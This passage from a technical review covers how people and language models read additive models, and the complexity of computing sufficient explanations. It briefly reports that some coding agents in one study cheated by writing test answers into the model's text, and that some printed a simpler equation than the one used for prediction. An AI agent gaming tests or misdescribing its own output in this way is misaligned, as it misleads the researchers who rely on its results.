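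The fitting method can greatly affect this effort. In one example, three methods produced curves for the same covariate with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and the formula predicts efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. An analyst can therefore make a model easier to read by choosing a smoother method, without removing any terms. But smoothing can also remove real jumps, which Chang and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer trees. The participants rated one curve at a time, so an analyst cannot use the formula to judge whether ten smooth curves are easier to read than two jagged ones.

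People may also differ in how many graphs they want. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, asked 108 people to play managers of a bicycle rental company and draw conclusions from an additive model of demand. The models had three to five curves and one to three heat maps, and all predicted about equally well. For some participants, a program tried different models and used their responses to find which kind suited them. It settled on different models for different participants. But the program chose partly at random, so some of this variety may not reflect the participants' needs.

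Personalisation made no significant difference to the quality of participants' conclusions, and people in both groups felt they understood the models well. Rosenberger and colleagues designed the experiment to test personalisation rather than the number of graphs, so it is only weak evidence that the exact number matters little between four and eight.

### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

Participants in the studies described so far mostly read displays about familiar topics, and few saw a heat map. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested both single-covariate graphs and heat maps with their intended readers. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of a German hospital reviewed parts of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. None knew about the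 study beforehand, and their only training was a ten-minute video.

The data allow 714 covariates, which would have meant 714 curves and more than 250,000 possible heat maps. The researchers had already reduced the model to 34 covariates (the average and the variability of 17 measurements over two days) and 34 of the 561 possible pairs. This smaller model ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 87.2 per cent for the model with all 714 covariates. Its 68 graphs were still too many for a questionnaire, so the doctors saw only eight, four of them heat maps.

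For each graph, a doctor read off the risk at a given value, found a value with a given risk, and judged three to five statements about it, such as that a respiratory rate of around 20 breaths per minute goes with the lowest risk. The doctors got 91 per cent of the readings and 83 per cent of the statements right. Medical specialists did best on the statements, at 89 per cent, and residents did worst, at 78 per cent.

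A score of 83 per cent is what we would expect if the doctors knew the answer to two-thirds of the yes-or-no statements and guessed the rest, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Each graph had an average of 3.75 statements, so if the errors were independent, a doctor would judge every statement about a graph correctly only about half of the time. Yet when asked how sure they were of understanding a graph, the doctors typically answered "certain". Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to read such models.

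Hegselmann and colleagues found no large difference between curves and heat maps. This is the most direct evidence for the view that people can read pairs of covariates as well as single ones, but the comparison favoured the heat maps. The researchers picked graphs that contained relevant medical information, and while choosing them had the impression that heat maps were often harder to interpret. Many heat maps had colours so faint that the highest and lowest risks were hard to find by eye, and the doctors made the same complaint about those they saw. The doctors could also point at any spot to display its exact value, so they did not have to judge it from the colour. With only two graphs of each type, and different statements for each graph, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in difficulty.

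The doctors also read each graph by itself. No task required them to add a heat map to the curves for its two covariates, which was the difficult step in the age and cancer example and becomes harder with more graphs per covariate. Hegselmann and colleagues met a similar problem with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The total score and its components each had their own curve, so a reader would have had to interpret all of these curves together.

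### From log-odds to probabilities

The risks in Hegselmann and colleagues' graphs were on the log-odds scale, and the doctors never had to convert them into probabilities. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether people can take the link function into account. In their example, two people with predicted risks of 10 and 25 per cent both increase a covariate whose weight is 1.61, and their risks rise to 36 and 62.5 per cent. If the threshold for "high risk" is 50 per cent, only the second person crosses it, and neither can tell this from the weight without doing the calculation.

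The participants were 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan. They saw a model's constant and two weights, its output for one case, and a change in one of the two covariates. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would do so by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They did this in six scenarios for an ordinary logistic model and for a version that works directly in probabilities, without knowing what kind of model either was. They had seen how each model behaved in three practice scenarios.

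Participants could easily work out the direction of the change from the sign of the weight, and the two versions differed little on that task. When asked for the size of the change, participants most often answered "don't know" for the logistic model, followed by a wrong answer, while most answers for the other version were right. The success rate was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the other version. Even so, most participants said that neither model was easier to use.

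The version that people understood better is a simple modification of the logistic model. Dervovic and colleagues replace the S-shaped link function with its best approximation by three straight pieces:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{score}}{5.2}\right)\right).$$

The analyst does not need to retrain the model. A weight of 1.61 now adds 31 percentage points, unless the result would fall outside the range from 0 to 100 per cent. In the example, the predicted risk rises from 8 to 39 per cent for one person and from 29 to 60 per cent for the other.

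On data about loans and bankruptcies, the straight-line change hardly affected how well the models ranked cases, but it made the probabilities less accurate. Any risk below 7 per cent becomes 0, and any risk above 93 per cent becomes 100 per cent. In data from one lender, about 80 per cent of the predictions from two of the modified models were exactly 0 or 100 per cent. The change would suit Hegselmann and colleagues' model badly, because the model's constant corresponds to a risk of 7.7 per cent, which the straight line would turn into 2.3 per cent. A patient whose terms lowered the score by just 0.12 from there would have a predicted risk of death of 0.

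Dervovic and colleagues tested weights and suggest repeating the experiment with curves, which require the same conversion. Most of these experts failed even with a model that had two covariates and no interactions, so limiting the number or order of terms cannot solve the problem. The problem does not arise for quantities such as house prices, which need no such link function. Abdul and colleagues chose a price model partly because people find it easier to reason about.

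### Spotting errors and editing the model

Caruana and colleagues' case for additive models rests largely on doctors noticing and correcting terms that make no medical sense, such as the one for asthma. This takes more than the ability to read a graph. Hegselmann and colleagues chose four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge and four that agreed with it. The doctors judged statements about the two kinds of graph roughly equally well, so implausible patterns did not stop them from reading what the graphs showed.

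The doctors had to say whether they would include each graph in the final model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only those that matched their knowledge. Two doctors who read a model equally well could therefore approve very different versions of it. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question leaves so much room for interpretation.

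The experiment also does not measure how many errors doctors would find by themselves. The questions pointed them to particular features of eight graphs, but in a real review they would get all 68 graphs and no hints. Finding one strange curve among 68 is probably harder than answering a question about it.

Editing is harder still, because the reader has to decide what a term should look like and what else has to change with it. The doctors could only keep or drop a graph, and Hegselmann and colleagues did not test the models that would have resulted. Dropping a term can leave an effect in the terms of correlated covariates. Interactions can add to the work, as they did when Hsiao and colleagues repaired their earthquake model, but that is a single case and did not test how well people edit.

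### Language models as readers

A language model can process a thousand graphs without fatigue, so using one could relax the limit on the number of terms. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested this by converting each curve into a list of intervals and heights. GPT-4 summarised each list separately, then described the whole model from the summaries. The additive structure makes this possible because each graph can be read separately. The text of their pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but the longest single graph took up only about a twentieth of it.

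GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It wrongly described nine of 50 other curves as steadily rising or falling, although most of those nine were nearly so. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, read only three of the 75 values correctly. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

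Bordt and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to look for surprising patterns. It reported that the predicted risk of death from pneumonia fell at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and suggested that there might be too few such patients or that they received more intensive care. A clinician judged the response accurate and potentially useful. To check that GPT-4 was using the graphs and not just relying on its training data, the researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called the result counterintuitive. These individual examples do not show how often GPT-4 would miss an error or report a false one.

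Even a fast reader who looks at graphs one at a time can miss an effect that is spread over a curve and several heat maps, because it may look unremarkable on each. The summaries would have to keep enough detail for the language model to piece the effect together, and Bordt and colleagues tested only single curves.

In a larger study, *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) fitted different kinds of models to artificial data, gave a language model only the printed text of each, and asked it to predict outputs, rank covariates or find the input that would produce a given output. GPT-4o passed 49 per cent of 157 tests when reading an explainable boosting machine and 69 per cent when reading a linear regression. The researchers then had coding agents write and revise new kinds of models to be accurate and to score well on a separate set of 43 tests. One of the resulting additive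 models scored 78 per cent on the 157 tests.

The successful designs strictly limited the length of the text. Some allowed only a few covariates or a few breakpoints per curve. Another printed a curve as a single slope if a straight line fitted it well enough, and as a short table otherwise. This is similar to Abdul and colleagues' simplification for people. However, some designs printed a simplified equation but predicted with a more complicated one, so the text did not describe the predictions exactly.

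The scores depend on the printed text as much as on the model. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, the boosting machine's score fell to almost zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was right by chance, so the low score does not show that GPT-5.4 cannot understand curves. Some of the coding agents also cheated by printing the answers to the 43 tests in the model's text, so the results on the other 157 are more informative.

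The tests do not reveal a limit on interaction order for language models either. Across all the models, GPT-4o passed 93 per cent of the tests on interactions of three or more covariates and 74 per cent of those on pairs, but there were only three tests of each kind, and they also differed in other ways. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to read the same texts, so it is unknown whether a model that suits a language model also suits a doctor.

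## Whether interactions make guaranteed explanations harder to compute

The results of reading experiments depend on who does the reading. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that doesn't need human readers. They consider one kind of model more interpretable than another if it takes less computing to answer a given question about its decisions. One of their questions is which covariates were enough to determine a decision. In their example, a journal's program rejects a submission because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else the submission contains.

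### Sufficient explanations

Let $x$ be the values for one patient and $S$ a set of covariates. $S$ is a sufficient explanation of the model's decision if

$$\text{decision}(z) = \text{decision}(x) \quad \text{whenever } z_S = x_S \text{ and } |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

Fixing the covariates in $S$ guarantees the decision even if the others vary by up to $\varepsilon$. Barceló and colleagues instead let the other covariates take any value. The set of all covariates is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set. A more modest goal is to find a sufficient set from which no covariate can be dropped, but such a set can be much larger than the smallest one.

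To check a set, a program has to rule out every input that might change the decision, and there may be infinitely many. For neural networks, a verifier does this. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as the score staying above zero, and either proves that the property holds throughout the range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Many verifiers calculate limits on the values each unit can reach, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller cases if the limits are too loose to settle it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a verifier called α,β-CROWN came first. The experiments described below use verifiers from the same family.

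Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem. Easy problems take polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. In the class NP, a proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method for solving the hardest problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The class coNP is the counterpart for claims that a single counterexample would refute. Checking whether a set is sufficient for a neural network is one of the hardest problems in coNP.

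Finding the smallest set is harder still, because a program has to search through the possible sets, about a million for twenty covariates, and each check is itself a hard problem. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is among the hardest problems in a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. For linear models, they prove that it takes only polynomial time.

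### Why single curves make it easier

In a model of order 1, each free covariate affects only its own curve. If each covariate has its own range, the worst case for the sum is the sum of the worst cases for the curves. Suppose a model classifies patients with a score of at least zero as high-risk, and one patient has a score of 1.0. The table gives the most that the score could fall if each covariate varied within its range.

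| Covariate | Largest fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.1 |
| Temperature | 0.3 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.8 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 1.2 |

The program frees the covariates with the smallest falls first. Heart rate, temperature and blood pressure can together lower the score by 0.9, which leaves it above zero. Freeing age as well could lower it by 1.7 and change the decision. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore age and blood urea nitrogen. No other choice can free more covariates, because swapping a freed covariate for one with a larger fall uses up more of the margin.

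The usual method for ordinary networks is a greedy search, which starts with all the covariates fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If it freed age first, it could then free only heart rate. It would end with three fixed covariates and be unable to free any of them, although a different set of two is enough.

The remaining difficulty is finding the lowest point of each curve. *Additive Models Explained* proves that finding the smallest explanation takes polynomial time if every covariate has a small, fixed set of possible values, because a program can then evaluate each curve at every value. With continuous covariates, it still takes polynomial time for cubic splines, whose lowest points can be calculated with a formula. For curves computed by neural networks or boosted trees, the problem is coNP-hard, though still easier than for unrestricted networks. Dividing continuous covariates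 into bins removes this difficulty.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turned the idea into a practical method for neural additive models of order 1:

1. For each curve, ask the verifier for limits on its lowest value within the range.
2. Ask whether the curve stays above the midpoint of those limits. The answer halves the uncertainty. Repeat until the program can rank all the covariates by their largest fall.
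3. Find how far down the ranking the program can free covariates, by testing the middle of the list and then the middle of whichever half contains the answer.

Each curve is a small network, and the program can process all the curves in parallel. For 30 covariates, step 3 needs about five queries to the whole model, while a greedy search needs 30. The table compares the method with two greedy searches, one that follows a fixed order and one that tries the covariates with the least influence first. It gives the average number of covariates in the explanation and the average time in seconds.

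| Dataset | Bassan and colleagues | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least influence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| HELOC (credit) | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

On HELOC, the method was slower but found much smaller sets. On the other credit dataset, the better greedy search found sets almost as small as the method's, so the order in which a greedy search tries the covariates matters a lot.

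Bassan and colleagues also replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds and gave smaller sets, but the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of them on the credit data and 25 per cent on HELOC. A sampled explanation therefore offers no guarantee. These results don't mean that most curves plotted from 1,000 points are wrong, because the samples also replaced the queries about many free covariates at once.

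### Interactions bring the difficulty back

When terms share covariates, a program can no longer rank the covariates by how far freeing each one can lower the model's output. The drop from freeing age, for example, may depend on whether blood pressure is also free. Two terms that both contain age may also reach their lowest values at different ages, so adding those lowest values can overstate how far the output can fall.

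Refaeli and colleagues state a theorem that the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard at some fixed interaction order, and so as hard as it is for unrestricted networks. They do not name the order, and their printed proof has a gap: it limits every term to a constant number of covariates but also requires one term to contain all of them. The proof therefore covers only models with a constant number of covariates, for which the problem is easy.

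The theorem is nevertheless true, and order 3 is enough. One of the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a game played with switches. The game has a list of winning combinations, each made of three switch settings. The first player sets some of the switches, then an opponent sets the rest. The first player wins if at least one combination on the list occurs.

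An additive model can represent this game. Each of the player's switches becomes a pair of covariates, "on" and "off", which both equal 1 in the case to be explained. For each pair, a term of order 2 subtracts a large penalty if both covariates are 0. Each winning combination has a term of order 3 that adds 1 if the combination occurs, and the constant is −½. If the explanation may contain only as many covariates as the player has switches, it has to fix one from each pair to rule out the penalty. These choices set the player's switches, and the explanation is sufficient exactly when those settings force a win. A standard trick replaces each term of order 3 with terms of order 2 by adding an extra covariate, so the problem is just as hard at order 2.

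Every term in this model is a table with at most eight cells, so the difficulty comes from how the terms combine, not from the neural networks. All the covariates are yes-or-no, which would make the problem easy if each term used only one covariate. The difficulty of computing guaranteed explanations rises most when a model goes from single-covariate terms to pairs.

### A stricter notion of sufficiency

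Refaeli and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this difficulty. One is to set a stricter requirement for explanations, so that a program can again treat each term separately. In their example, a model has three yes-or-no covariates and two terms that share $x_2$. The explanation fixes $x_1$ and $x_3$ at 1 and lets $x_2$ vary.

| Value of $x_2$ | Term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Term for $x_2$ and $x_3$ | Score |
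|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both terms | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both terms | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in one term, 1 in the other | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is positive for both possible values of $x_2$, so the explanation is sufficient. The stricter notion lets each term have its own value of $x_2$. The explanation then fails because the last row counts as a possible case, although no real input can produce it. Any set that passes the stricter test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest set that passes may contain more covariates than ordinary sufficiency requires.

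Let $F(x)$ be the score and $\Delta_T(S)$ the most that term $T$ can move the score towards the opposite decision when its covariates outside $S$ vary. A set $S$ passes the stricter test if

$$\sum_T \Delta_T(S) \le |F(x)|.$$

A curve has one such worst case to bound, a pair has three and a triple has seven, because any combination of a term's covariates may be free. A model with curves for 22 covariates and terms for all their pairs therefore has 715 worst cases, compared with 22 for the curves alone.

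The verifier supplies a lower and an upper limit for each worst case. An optimisation program then finds the smallest set twice, once using the lower limits and once using the upper ones. If both sets have the same size, the one based on the upper limits is the answer. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the limits and the program runs again. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but each round involves NP-hard problems, so the method is tractable only if the verifier and the optimisation program solve these quickly enough in practice.

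Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine datasets with neural additive models that contained all pairs of covariates. They let each continuous covariate vary by a tenth of its standard deviation. Their method was faster than both greedy searches on eight datasets but found the smallest sets on only four. On HELOC, its sets contained 38 per cent of the covariates on average, compared with 72 and 78 per cent for the greedy searches. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, its sets contained 51 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the better greedy search.

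On two datasets with eight covariates each, trying every subset also found the true smallest sets. The stricter notion gave sets that averaged 0.82 covariates instead of 0.62 for diabetes, and 1.57 instead of 1.26 for Californian house prices. Trying every subset was about as fast on these datasets, but with 20 covariates it did not finish a single case.

### Keeping linked covariates in small groups

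The other way around the difficulty is to keep the ordinary notion of sufficiency but use the restricted models from the accuracy comparison. In these models, the terms link covariates, directly or through a chain, only into small groups. Different groups share no covariates, so their worst cases add up exactly, as those of single curves do. A program can treat each group as one large term and apply the same method. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, if the groups stay below a fixed size, this method finds the smallest sufficient explanation in a number of rounds proportional to the size of the model.

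A low order does not guarantee small groups. If a model with 22 covariates pairs the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, it uses only 21 of the 231 possible pairs, but they join all the covariates into one group with about 4.2 million worst cases to bound. Eleven separate pairs would have only 33, and even a model of order 3, with seven separate triples and one single curve, would have only 50. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the chain, but it doesn't prove that the chain is hard to explain, since another algorithm might exploit its structure.

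Of the models discussed earlier, GAMI-Net's bicycle model has 20 interacting pairs among its 12 covariates, so at least one group must contain more than four covariates. Wood and colleagues' model of British smoke has three terms of order 3, but its largest group contains only five of the eleven covariates: the year, the day of the year, the weekday and the two map coordinates.

The next table gives Refaeli and colleagues' results for models with small groups, which were almost as accurate as models with all pairs. The percentages are average shares of the covariates.

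| Dataset | Their method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least influence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.5% (867 s) | 25.7% (1,070 s) | 23.7% (1,090 s) |
| Bicycle rentals | 23.5% (243 s) | 29.1% (582 s) | 32.7% (2,216 s) |
| Breast cancer | 1.6% (46 s) | 2.4% (172 s) | 1.7% (166 s) |
| Californian house prices | 15.7% (50 s) | 16.9% (10 s) | 15.8% (10 s) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7% (40 s) | 31.5% (1,334 s) | 23.7% (168 s) |
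| Diabetes | 8.8% (69 s) | 11.6% (79 s) | 9.7% (59 s) |
| German credit | 31.3% (216 s) | 66.3% (3,064 s) | 54.8% (1,620 s) |
| Heart disease | 18.9% (183 s) | 24.5% (921 s) | 24.9% (1,445 s) |
| HELOC (credit) | 21.1% (710 s) | 55.2% (2,991 s) | 62.3% (3,216 s) |

The method found the smallest sets on all nine datasets, as the theorem implies, but its advantage ranged from negligible for house prices to very large for HELOC. Some of the gap on HELOC may come from greedy searches that ran out of time. In the experiment with the stricter notion, the method and the fixed-order search both finished only 70 of the 2,000 HELOC cases. On the breast cancer data, the average explanation contained 1.6 per cent of the 30 covariates, or about half a covariate. For many of these patients, the explanation was empty because no change within the allowed range could alter the decision.

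Refaeli and colleagues chose the groups themselves in these experiments. When they instead let SIAN select the interactions on the diabetes and heart disease data, the largest groups had only three or four covariates, and their method solved every case.

A comparison with single curves shows more directly what the interactions cost:

| Dataset | Single curves | Small groups of pairs | All pairs, stricter notion |
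|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7 covariates (1.7 s) | 2.8 (243 s) | 4.0 (61 s) |
| Californian house prices | 1.2 (5.8 s) | 1.3 (50 s) | 1.6 (72 s) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3.7 (3.9 s) | 2.6 (40 s) | 6.6 (26 s) |
| Heart disease | 2.9 (1.1 s) | 2.5 (183 s) | 3.8 (131 s) |

Interactions can make explanations much harder to compute without making them larger. With small groups of pairs, the explanations took 9 to 171 times as long to compute as with single curves, but on two datasets they were smaller.

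Computation took even longer at higher orders. On the bicycle data, the average time rose from 243 seconds at order 2 to 914 seconds at order 3. At order 4, the method finished only 32 per cent of the cases within the one-hour limit. The maximum group size also rose with the order, so the order alone may not explain the slowdown.

### Computing cost is not human understanding

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by how hard explanations are to compute, and there are good reasons not to define it that way. A spline and a neural network can produce curves that look identical on a plot, so a person would find them equally easy to read. But finding the smallest explanation takes polynomial time for a model made of splines and can be much harder for one made of networks.

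Which type of model is easier to explain also depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder for decision trees than for linear models, but counting how many of the possible inputs lead to a given decision once some covariates are fixed is easier for decision trees. For additive models of order 1, *Additive Models Explained* proves that exact Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision are as hard to compute as the hardest counting problems, even when every covariate has only a few values. For a predicted quantity such as a price, they take polynomial time.

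A worst-case result may also be a poor guide to ordinary cases. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, cites the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method that can take exponential time but hardly ever does. The experiments partly support this objection, since Refaeli and colleagues could explain most decisions of models with all pairwise interactions. But the failures at order 4 show that the difficulty can still appear in practice.

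Explanations can also be too large for a person to take in, as *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns. It says that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic remedy. Marques-Silva describes a compromise that allows smaller sets of covariates but guarantees the decision only with high probability. The size also depends on how much the free covariates may vary. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous covariates in the heart disease data vary over their entire observed range, the average explanation under the stricter notion grew from about four covariates to eight, out of 13. The short explanations in the tables therefore have a rather weak guarantee, which covers only small changes in the continuous covariates.

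A decision can also have very many sufficient explanations, as *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out. Refaeli and colleagues describe a patient for whom their model predicts no heart disease. Their method fixed five covariates: the type of chest pain, the resting electrocardiogram, angina during exercise, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram, and thalassaemia status. A greedy search fixed eight, including sex and maximum heart rate but not thalassaemia. Both sets guarantee the decision, so a doctor who saw only one might misjudge which covariates matter. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no set of four covariates would guarantee the decision, but their method establishes this only for the stricter notion.

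Some of the inputs that a guaranteed explanation has to cover could never occur. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, for instance, a program that lets two covariates vary might consider a patient with more hospital visits in the past six months than in the past year. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes definitions that take constraints between covariates into account, which also avoids some superfluous and redundant explanations. But constraints link covariates just as interactions do. The worst cases of two curves may be impossible together, so even a model of order 1 can lose the property that made its explanations easy to compute.

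A sufficient explanation also leaves out how the covariates affect the prediction. The five covariates for the heart patient guarantee the prediction, but a doctor still has to read the model's terms to learn whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and which of them interact.
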